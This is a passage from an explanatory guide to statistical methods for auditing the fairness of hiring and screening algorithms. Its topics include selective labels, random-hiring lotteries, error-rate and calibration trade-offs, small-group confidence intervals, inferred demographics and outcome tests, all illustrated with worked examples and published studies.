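where *y* is 1 for those the firm hired and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the model's picks who had an interview. Suppose the model picks 100 people, each with a 5% chance of an interview. If five get one and the firm hires one of the five, the estimate is (1/0.05)/100, or 20%. This is how Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates of their two models' picks, 32% and 27%. The recruiters' 10% needed no estimating, because it is the share of their interviewees whom the firm actually hired.

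*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a related method, which fits a model to the people with recorded outcomes and uses it to predict outcomes for everyone else. Both methods assume that, among people who look alike in the data, those selected are no better than those turned away.

In the running example, suppose the auditor knows only each applicant's group and whether they had a career break. The only applicants with breaks are 100 able people in B. The employer hired ten of them, all of whom did well, so the auditor correctly infers that the other 90 would have done well too. Of the 300 hires from B without a break, 80% did well, so the auditor infers that 480 of the 600 rejected applicants without a break could do the job. The true number is 60. The auditor's estimate is too high because the model used other details of the applications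 to tell able people from the rest, and the auditor didn't have those details.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include all the information behind past decisions, because those decisions can leave some kinds of people with no recorded outcomes. This may not happen with human recruiters, because they are inconsistent. Li and colleagues found that everyone their models picked had some chance of an interview. But if an employer always follows a model with a fixed cutoff, nobody below the cutoff has an outcome to reweight. These corrections are therefore better suited to comparing a proposed model with past human decisions than to auditing a model already in use.

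Differences between reviewers can help when the data leave something out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the observation that someone whom one decision-maker turned down might have got through with another. Suppose an employer assigns applicants to reviewers at random. Out of every 100 applicants, a strict reviewer advances 30, of whom 24 succeed, and a lenient one advances 45, of whom 30 succeed. If the lenient reviewer would have advanced everyone the strict one did, the extra 15 people include six successes:

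(30 − 24) / (45 − 30) = 40%

An auditor can compare this rate between the two groups to see whether borderline applicants from one would have done better than those from the other.

Li and colleagues had random assignment of this kind. Among the 54 screeners who handled more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile of leniency granted interviews 50% more often than one at the 25th. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better at interview than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests that the screeners were not spotting hidden quality, and it supports the reweighted estimates.

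They also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. The firm hired 8.5% of those the hire-predicting model scored above the median and 5.6% of those it scored lower. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed much more clearly in race and ethnicity, as 4.5% of the high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of the low scorers.

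This design provides no evidence about applicants whom every reviewer would reject. It also doesn't work on a model that applies the same cutoff to everyone, unless the employer varies the cutoff at random.

An auditor who makes no assumptions can calculate bounds, as Gerchick and colleagues did for missing group records. In the running example, anywhere from none to all of the rejected applicants might be able, so the model could be advancing from 34% to 100% of able applicants in A and from 27% to 100% in B. Assuming that rejected applicants are no more likely to be able than hired ones raises the lower limits only to 38% and 31%. The true figures are 80% and 62.5%, but the bounds are far too wide to show this difference.

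### Hiring some rejected applicants at random

The most reliable way to find out how rejected applicants would have done is to hire some of them. If the employer picks them by lottery, they are representative of everyone the model rejected, so the auditor needs no assumptions about the missing data.

The difficulty is the number required. To detect a difference between two rates *a* and *b* at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists), each group needs about

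*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

With rates of 12.9% and 21.7%, that is about 285 people per group. Smaller lotteries would usually miss the gap.

| Rejected applicants hired from each group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 285 | 80% |

The employer would have to hire 570 people its model had rejected, on top of the 690 it hired anyway. Hardly any employer would agree to that, because about 470 of those 570 could not do the job.

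Answering a more focused question takes far fewer people. If earlier tests have shown that the model penalises career breaks, the auditor can hold one lottery among group B's rejected applicants with breaks and another among those without. If ten people are hired from each lottery, typically all ten with breaks would be able, compared with one of the ten without. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 8,000. However, this method can only confirm a suspicion the auditor already has.

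Another way to cut the cost is to advance the lottery winners to a later stage of the selection process, such as an interview or a paid work test, instead of hiring them. The drawback is that the outcome is then a judgement about how someone might perform. Whoever makes that judgement should not know how each candidate reached that stage.

Aka and colleagues took this precaution when they tested whether an AI interviewer's report helped recruiters choose candidates. The hiring managers who held the final interviews did not know which recruiters had seen the reports. They passed 46% of candidates shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted without one. The gap of 17.5 percentage points had a standard error of 8.5, so it was barely statistically significant. The study did not track candidates after they were hired.

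Random hiring also raises ethical problems because it can harm people other than the employer. A nurse who can't do the job endangers patients, so for such work a lottery should include only people who hold the necessary licence and have passed any safety checks. Someone who leaves a steady job for one they soon lose is worse off than if the employer had rejected them. A fixed-term trial on clear terms reduces that risk.

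If the number of jobs is fixed, each place filled by lottery also displaces an applicant the model would have advanced. In the example, about 83% of the people the model advances can do the job, compared with about 18% of those it rejects. Filling 100 places by lottery would therefore mean about 65 fewer able hires.

But the model turns down 150 able people in group B in every round without anyone finding out. For most jobs, randomly inviting applicants to a short paid work test seems easier to defend than hiring at random or never checking.

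Taking 285 people from each group by lottery would give rejected applicants from A a 46% chance of a place and those from B a 41% chance, and an applicant could challenge that difference as discrimination in itself. Using the same odds for everyone avoids this but requires a few more hires. The employer can also announce that it fills some places by lottery without telling managers who won them.

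*Hiring as Exploration* includes a model that gives credit for uncertainty, which is a partial alternative to a lottery. It ranked each applicant by the predicted chance of being hired plus 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was compared with past cases. An employer using it would gather outcomes for the kinds of applicants it has the fewest outcomes for, and would lose less quality than with a lottery. But the people it picks are not a random sample of those rejected, so their results can't simply be applied to the rest.

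Li and colleagues could test their model only on old records. In their example, the model would pick 50 theatre graduates, but recruiters had interviewed only five of them. The model can learn only from those five, and if they were the best of the 50, it will overestimate theatre graduates in the next round.

### Studies that followed applicants after selection

Few studies have followed people from a model's score into the job. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in which a firm interviewed candidates whom an algorithm had picked but human screeners had not. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and receive an offer than candidates picked by both. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

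Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the hires they analysed. Among these, the people recruiters would have been most likely to interview were significantly less likely to get a top rating. Scores from the model trained to predict hires had a slight, non-significant positive relationship with top ratings. Li and colleagues warn that the sample is highly selected. All 180 had passed the whole selection process, so range restriction may have weakened or distorted both results.

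The largest recent experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested an AI interviewer rather than a screening model. It randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The results depend heavily on which applicants are counted in the denominator.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
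|---|---|---|
| Received an offer, of all applicants | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job, of all applicants | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month, of all applicants | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, of those who accepted an offer | 56.5% | 60.1% |
| Still employed after a month, of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The last row comes from dividing the study's published counts. Chicago Booth's account of the study says that AI-interviewed people who had started work were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, but that figure is for people who had accepted an offer. Among people who started, both groups stayed at the same rate. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of those hired. An audit that waited for the first annual review could lose many people, since 18% left within a month.

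Avery and colleagues came closest to a holdout audit without selective labels. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and invited applicants to record answers to five questions. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings. A year later, the researchers searched LinkedIn for all 1,019 scored applicants, regardless of score, and found about 80% of them.

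A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI score was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having found a new job or role, compared with an average chance of about 44%. The same increase in the recruiters' score was associated with a 3.9-point higher chance. When one regression included both scores, the associations were 6.8 points for the AI score and 0.9 points for the recruiters' score, but the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level. Even the AI score explained just 2% of the variation in who found a new job, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14.

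Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. The interview platform serves most of the largest US companies, so some applicants may have gained or lost other jobs because those employers used the same tool. In that case, the score would partly predict its own effects. Only 40% of the people invited to record an interview completed one, and women were about five percentage points less likely to do so than men, so the audit leaves out many of the people the process affected.

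They also tested whether the scores predicted outcomes equally well for different groups and found no difference by gender or ethnicity. This is weak evidence that the scores work equally well for everyone. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that if the AI score had been twice as predictive for men as for women, a study this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

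Some newer work uses outcomes closer to job performance. *Improving AI Hiring*, a research centre's summary of a field experiment, describes an algorithm trained to predict the productivity of microfinance loan officers. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler report in *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring* that adding survey measures of applicants' behaviour markedly improved the predictions. In a registered trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, researchers plan to randomly assign applicants to four selection processes and collect new hires' performance reviews after three, six and 12 months.

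## Comparing error rates between groups

A correlation describes how well scores track performance, but screening ends in a decision to advance or reject each applicant. If an auditor has a recorded outcome for every applicant, they can count the wrong decisions in each group and see which group those errors harm more. Job performance is missing for rejected applicants, but in the running example the auditor can use the past reviewers' labels, which cover all 2,000 people.

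### The table of right and wrong decisions

"Suitable" in this table means that the reviewers labelled the applicant suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and advanced (true positives) | 320 | 240 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 80 | 60 |
| Unsuitable but advanced (false positives) | 60 | 70 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives) | 540 | 630 |

The usual measures come from dividing these counts by different totals.

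| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of suitable applicants who advance | 320/400 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of unsuitable applicants who advance | 60/600 = 10% | 70/700 = 10% |
| Precision: share of advanced applicants who are suitable | 320/380 = 84.2% | 240/310 = 77.4% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are suitable | 80/620 = 12.9% | 60/690 = 8.7% |

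A false negative harms a suitable applicant, who loses the chance of a job. A false positive harms the employer, who wastes an interview or makes a bad hire, and if interview slots are limited, it can also keep out a suitable applicant. Low precision can also harm suitable applicants, though less obviously. If recruiters notice that the people advanced from group B disappoint more often, they may start to discount the model's recommendations for everyone in B, including the 240 who deserved them.

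A model satisfies equalized odds, as defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), when its true and false positive rates are both equal across groups. The model in the example meets this criterion if the auditor accepts the labels.

A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score succeed at the same rate, whatever their group. To check this, an auditor sorts applicants into score bands and compares the share of suitable people in each band between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a calibration failure in COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Among defendants with a score of seven, more than 60% of the men reoffended, compared with fewer than 50% of the women. Because the score did not account for sex, it overstated the risk for women.

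When the only possible outputs are "advance" and "reject", calibration requires each of the last two rows of the table to have the same value for both groups. The model in the example isn't calibrated, because a candidate it advances has an 84% chance of being suitable in group A and a 77% chance in group B.

Audits may use different denominators for the same error rate, so it helps to check which one was used. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), from LinkedIn's fairness team, defines a "false positive rate" as false positives divided by everyone in the group, including suitable applicants. By that formula, the false positive rates in the example are 6% in A and 7% in B, even though unsuitable applicants have the same 10% chance of advancing in both groups.

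### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

In the example, groups A and B have equal error rates but unequal precision. No adjustment to the model would make all of these measures equal at the levels shown, because the base rate, the share of a group who are suitable, is 40% in A and 30% in B.

Take a group of *n* applicants with base rate *p*. The model advances TPR × *pn* suitable people and FPR × (1 − *p*)*n* unsuitable ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The number of unsuitable people it advances for each suitable one is therefore

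(1 − precision) / precision = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (FPR / TPR)

In the example, FPR/TPR is 0.125 in both groups. Multiplying this by the ratio of unsuitable to suitable applicants gives the number of unsuitable people selected per suitable one, which is 0.19 in A (0.125 × 0.6/0.4) and 0.29 in B (0.125 × 0.7/0.3). If the groups have equal error rates above zero, their precision can be equal only if their base rates are equal too.

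Suppose the employer requires 84.2% precision in both groups. If the model still advances 240 suitable people from B, it can advance only 45 unsuitable ones, so B's false positive rate has to fall to 6.4% while A's stays at 10%. B's rate can't stay at 10%, because the model would then have to advance 373 suitable people from a group that has only 300.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a rearranged version of this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. (In hiring the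 harms are the other way round, because a false positive is good news for a defendant's counterpart, the applicant.)

There is one loophole. A model that never advances anyone unsuitable has 100% precision in every group, even if it misses a fifth of the suitable people in each. That loophole closes if the rejections must also mean the same thing in both groups, as calibration requires. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores. They ask for three things:

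- Within each group, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score are suitable.
- Suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why these clash. Let *s* be the average score of suitable people and *u* that of unsuitable people. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals the base rate, so

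*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u* = *p*, or *u* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.7, *u* has to be 0.20 in group A and 0.13 in group B. The two values of *u* can match only if *s* is 1 and *u* is 0. So all three conditions hold together only when the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

The same paper proves that a model can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of those special cases approximately holds, so the conflict is mild when base rates are similar. If 38% of group B were suitable instead of 30%, the model's precision for B would be 83.1%, about one percentage point below its precision for A, and few people would object to the difference.

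### How one cutoff produces different error rates

Error rates can also differ when a model's scores are perfectly calibrated and the same cutoff applies to everyone. Suppose another employer's model estimates each applicant's chance of being suitable and advances everyone above 50%, and its estimates are right on average for both groups.

| Estimated chance | Applicants from A | Of these, suitable | Applicants from B | Of these, suitable |
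|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |

The model advances 420 of the 540 suitable people in A (78%) and 260 of the 440 in B (59%). It also advances 39% of the unsuitable people in A and 25% of those in B. Precision is 70% in A and 65% in B. Two people with the same estimate always get the same decision, but these rates differ because B has fewer people far above the cutoff and more below it, a distortion known as inframarginality.

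Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect how ability is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. They prefer to treat people with the same estimated risk the same way. To match A's true positive rate, this employer would instead have to advance about 205 people from B whose estimate is 40% and reject all 200 people from A with the same estimate. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise objects that equal false positive rates require different cutoffs for different groups. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

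False positive rates are a poor way to check whether a model works well only for the majority, which is the reasonable worry behind calls for equal error rates. Using the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made predictions for Black defendants worse by lumping low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

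The false positive rate also depends on who else applies. In the running example, if another 700 clearly unqualified people from group B applied and the model rejected them all, B's false positive rate would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the model's decisions about everyone else stayed the same.

Calibration has its own weakness, because a model can be calibrated while ignoring useful information. In the table above, 44% of group B are suitable. A model that gave everyone in B an estimate of 44% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but it would reject all 440 suitable people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. An auditor who finds good calibration should also check that the scores separate suitable from unsuitable people about equally well within each group.

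### Pairwise accuracy in rankings

For a ranking, the auditor can compare people instead of counting decisions at a cutoff. Pairwise accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen suitable applicant ranks above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Within one group this is the AUC. Between groups there are two figures, because the suitable person can come from either:

accuracy for A against B = pairs with the suitable A member on top / (suitable members of A × unsuitable members of B)

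In the earlier list of ten, group A holds places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and group B holds places 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the top three people from each group are suitable. The ranking is then perfect within each group. Suitable members of A also rank above unsuitable members of B in all six possible pairs, but suitable members of B rank above unsuitable members of A in only three of six. For example, the suitable member of B in sixth place ranks below the unsuitable member of A in fifth.

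Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a similar pattern in scores they trained on the COMPAS data. Within-group accuracy was similar, at 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. But when the model compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it rated the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races swapped, it rated the white defendant as safer 81% of the time. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) also recommends these between-group comparisons because they show whether ranking mistakes come at the expense of one group as a whole.

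Such a gap still doesn't prove that the model relies on a proxy. In the table of estimated chances, counting ties as half, accuracy is 75% within A and 72% within B. Between groups, it is 83% when the suitable person comes from A and 63% when they come from B. Those estimates are calibrated and treat equal scores equally, yet they produce almost the same pattern as COMPAS. Like the error rates, between-group accuracy reflects both the model's mistakes and differences in the groups' score distributions.

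The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups give 36 accuracy figures, including those for comparisons within a group, and some will be based on very few pairs of candidates. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) suggests averaging each group's accuracy over the groups it is compared with, which leaves six figures.

### Confidence intervals for small groups

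An error rate uses only part of a group. The true positive rate depends on suitable applicants alone, so a group of 130 people may supply only 40 cases. Suppose the model advances 28 of those 40, or 70%, compared with 320 of 400 in a larger group, or 80%. For a rate *r* based on *n* people, a 95% interval that works reasonably well in small samples, the Wilson interval, is

[*r* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

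This gives 55% to 82% for the small group and 76% to 84% for the large one. Combining the two by a standard method gives an interval of about −3 to 26 percentage points for the gap. The data are compatible with no gap, and also with a model that misses suitable people from the small group more than twice as often as suitable people from the large one.

Some audits report error rates only for groups above a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 100 records, 30 positives and 30 negatives. That minimum is low, because if a model advances 24 of 30 suitable people, the interval still runs from 63% to 90%. The same paper shows that borderline verdicts can change when the same model is run with different numerical settings. In one set of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, 17 had an interval that included the pass mark. Changing the settings changed six of those 17 verdicts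 and none of the other 43.

Its counts also include repeat visits by the same hospital patients, so 31 cases in one group came from only 24 people. Hiring data have the same problem when people apply more than once.

Osoba and colleagues treat a gap as significant only if the groups' intervals don't overlap. This rule is easy to explain but misses some real gaps. Suppose a model advances 320 of 400 suitable people from one group and 292 of 400 from another. The intervals are 76–84% and 68–77%. These overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a *z* of 2.3. The auditor should calculate an interval for the gap instead of comparing the two groups' intervals.

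The sample-size formula for random hiring gives about 290 suitable applicants from each group as the number needed to detect a difference between true positive rates of 70% and 80%. If 30% of applicants are suitable, that means nearly 1,000 applicants per group. For smaller groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) advises reporting the smallest gap the data could have detected and calling the result unresolved. When an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends using other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

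### Intersections and many comparisons

Comparing error rates by one characteristic at a time can miss differences between subgroups defined by two. Suppose a model assesses 100 suitable candidates from each of four groups: younger women, older women, younger men and older men. It advances 90 of the younger women and 90 of the older men, but only 70 of the older women and 70 of the younger men. The true positive rate is 80% for women, men, older people and younger people, so separate audits by sex and age would show no difference.

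*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. DeepSeek R1's lowest impact ratios were 0.85 by sex and 0.81 by race, which pass the four-fifths rule, but its lowest ratio for race and sex combined was 0.62, which fails. All the general-purpose language models failed the rule when race and sex were combined. The one model that passed was made by Eightfold, the researchers' employer. The researchers had a record of which candidates succeeded, but the only results they published by group were selection rates, so readers can't tell whether the models missed more suitable people in the low-scoring groups.

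Part of any such drop is due to chance, because the lowest of 14 measured rates will usually be lower than the lowest of two, even if every group has the same true rate. Suppose each group has 100 suitable people, and the model's true rate of advancing them is 80% in every group. On average, the measured rates of two groups will differ by 4 or 5 percentage points, while the highest and lowest of 14 will differ by about 14. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that common summaries of disparity across groups exaggerate it for this reason, most of all when some groups are small. The usual remedy, resampling the data to get a confidence interval, adds more noise, and the resulting intervals often miss the true value.

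Testing two error rates in each of 14 groups requires 28 tests. If the tests were independent and the model had no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 76%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0018. This raises the number of suitable applicants needed to detect a gap between 70% and 80% from about 290 to about 580 per group. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It also helps to choose a few comparisons beforehand, as with the outcomes in a holdout audit. For example, if complaints have come from older women, the test could compare older women with everyone else.

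### Pooling related jobs

An employer with several similar jobs can combine their data to get more cases. The auditor should calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps, because adding up all the applicants would bring back Simpson's paradox. If a job has *m* suitable applicants from group A and *n* from group B, its usual weight is *mn*/(*m* + *n*), which is larger for jobs with many suitable applicants from both groups.

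| Job | Suitable A advanced | Suitable B advanced | Gap | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 90 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 10 points | 1.7 |
| Help desk | 80 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 10 points | 1.4 |
| Claims desk | 70 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 10 points | 1.2 |
| Combined | | | 10 points | 2.4 |

None of the jobs has a significant gap by itself, but the three together do. Combining them makes sense only if the jobs use the same model or similar ones and the gaps are in the same direction, since opposite gaps would cancel out.

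Data from other groups can also help estimate a small group's rate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one model of how performance depends on people's attributes. On two public datasets and some partly artificial ones, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate from its own members, especially for small groups. But the estimates depend on the choice of regression. One that simply added an effect of sex to an effect of age would estimate 80% for all four groups in the example with older women. The method includes a check of how well the regression fits, which can expose that mistake if there are enough data.

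Merging groups is a cruder way to deal with sparse data. For a ranking test, Osoba and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members of LinkedIn into one group and everyone else into another, because six separate groups would have left too few pairs to compare. They found no significant under-ranking of the combined group in the top six places. The test could still have missed a penalty against one of the three groups if an advantage for another offset it.

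### When the auditor guesses group membership

All these calculations need to know who belongs to which group. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, so it estimates the rest with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that combines a person's surname with their address using census data:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

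Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live in the applicant's postcode. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

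The auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group or split them between groups by probability, for example counting someone as 67% of a Black applicant and 33% of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example of how assignment can go wrong. A bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 applicants belong to group A, and nobody in a poor one, where 70 of 100 belong to group B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will report 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

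Weighting by probability gives the correct 40 points here because the bank treats neighbours alike, but it fails when a model treats neighbours from different groups differently. Suppose a screening model advances 80% of suitable applicants from A and 60% from B in both neighbourhoods. The overall rates are then 74% in the rich neighbourhood and 66% in the poor one. The true gap between the groups is 20 points, but assigning people by neighbourhood gives 8 and weighting gives 3. Weighting can therefore miss most of the discrimination an auditor is looking for, even though it avoids exaggerating the gap in the bank example. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) also found that ignoring errors in guessed group membership led auditors of online advertising to miss real skew.

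An auditor could correct the estimate by assuming that each group's rate is the same in both neighbourhoods. That recovers 80% and 60% in the hiring example, but in the bank example it gives group A an approval rate of 175%. Every correction needs some such assumption, because guesses alone generally can't determine the true gap, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surnames have no further effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded attributes. That assumption would be risky for a model that reads names on résumés. Reporting a range is safer, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) provides such bounds for false negative rates.

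Auditors may not be allowed to guess applicants' demographics. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reports that under New York City's guidance, auditors should not infer demographic data for the city's required bias audits. Asking applicants, and explaining that the hiring team won't see their answers, avoids most of the problems with guessing, though some people will still decline.

### The label must mean the same in every group

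Larger samples and accurate group records make the error rates more precise, but they don't correct label bias. That bias can affect every rate in this section because each one sorts applicants by their label.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) tests how well six measures, including gaps in true and false positive rates, detect biased labels. The researchers started with scores for how likely people were to sign up for a public service, then biased the labels by marking white people positive from a score of 0.3 and Black people only from 0.7. When the two groups had the same true base rate, most of the measures responded clearly to this bias. When the base rates differed, all six indicated bias even with the unbiased labels, and biasing the labels barely changed most of them. An auditor with a single dataset could not have told unfair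 labels from a real difference between the groups.

In the running example, the label is wrong for the 100 able applicants with career breaks. Ninety of them are among group B's 630 "correct" rejections, and the other ten count as false positives.

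## Comparing success rates among those selected

An auditor who distrusts past reviewers' labels can instead look at how people perform after an employer selects them. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, called the outcome test, in 1957. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. Likewise, if the people an employer selects from one group later perform better than those it selects from another, the employer may have held the first group to a higher standard.

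The test compares groups on precision, the share of selected applicants who succeed, so it needs no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. The test is limited because this share can differ between groups even when every applicant must meet the same standard.

### How one cutoff can look like two

Take the employer in the previous section whose model correctly estimates each applicant's chance of success and advances everyone above 50%.

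| Estimated chance of success | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 60% | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 40% | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| 20% | 200 | 300 | 60% |

Of those who advance, 70% from A and 65% from B succeed. The outcome test therefore suggests that A faced a higher bar, even though the cutoff was 50% for everyone. The rates differ because half of those who advance from A have an 80% chance of success, while only a quarter of those from B do.

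Inframarginality distorts this employer's success rates, just as it distorted its error rates. A success rate averages over everyone above the cutoff, so it doesn't show where the cutoff is. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example with smooth curves in which a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers repay in one group and 64% in the other.

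Equal success rates can also mislead. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes a model that underestimates the chance of success of everyone in one group by 20 percentage points. With a cutoff of 60%, members of that group need a true chance of 80% to be selected. But the other group has more people at the very top, so the success rate among those selected is 90% in both groups.

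### People just above the cutoff

One remedy is to compare only the people who barely passed, by running Cleary's regression only on scores just above the cutoff. If everyone faced the same standard, these people should do about equally well, whatever their group.

Yu and Saint-Jacques did this for an old version of InstaJob, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about new job postings. It scored each member on whether they would apply and whether a recruiter would then pay attention to the application. Among members in the lowest tenth of scores that still triggered a notification, men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, so by this measure women faced a lower bar. Correcting this by reallocating notifications would have raised the total outcome by almost 1%.

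Rankings have no single cutoff, but an auditor can compare candidates in adjacent positions. In an unbiased ranking, the higher-ranked candidate should do at least as well on average. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, used InstaJob scores to rank the top 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten pairs of adjacent positions, and the difference was significant at eight.

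Both results depend on what counts as a good outcome. If recruiters pay more attention to men's applications than to equally good ones from women, men will have better outcomes at the same score, and the correction will send men more notifications. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this because they set out to measure only the bias that the algorithm adds to its users' own bias.

### Combining success rates with selection rates

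Many auditors don't have individual scores, but Gaebler and Goel's test needs only each group's selection rate and the success rate of those selected. If one group has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate than another, the test indicates that it faced a higher threshold. Any other combination is inconclusive.

The proof starts by supposing that B did not face a higher threshold than A, and considers two cases:

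- If B is the stronger group, more of its members clear any given threshold. B's selection rate is therefore at least as high as A's.
- If B is the weaker group, its members who clear a given threshold have a lower average chance of success than A's. Lowering the threshold for B only reduces that average, so B's success rate is no higher than A's.

In each case one of the two signs is missing. Both can appear together only if B's threshold is higher, so the auditor doesn't need to know which group is stronger.

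Let *f*_A(*r*) and *f*_B(*r*) be how common a chance of success *r* is in each group. The argument requires the ratio *f*_B(*r*)/*f*_A(*r*) to be monotonic. Equivalently, as *r* increases, B's share of applicants with that chance must either never rise or never fall. In the table above, B's share falls from 60% to 25%, so the condition holds.

The next table shows the test results for the same employer under three rules for group B. Under all three, the employer selects 60% of group A, and 70% of those people succeed.

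| Rule for group B | B's selection rate | B's success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff as A | 40% | 65% | Inconclusive |
| Same cutoff, but half of those with a 60% chance are also rejected | 25% | 68% | Inconclusive |
| Cutoff of 70% | 10% | 80% | B faced a higher threshold |

The second rule treats B more harshly, but the test misses this because B's success rate started out far below A's. Gaebler and Goel note in the published 2025 version of their paper that the test detects only severe discrimination when the groups' base rates are far apart.

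### When the condition fails

Gaebler and Goel also show how the test can give a false alarm. In their example, a bank applies the same 50% threshold to everyone and lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other. The repayment rates are 62% and 67%. The second group's lower lending rate and higher repayment rate both suggest that it faced a higher threshold, although it did not. A larger share of its applicants are very likely or very unlikely to repay, so the ratio is not monotonic.

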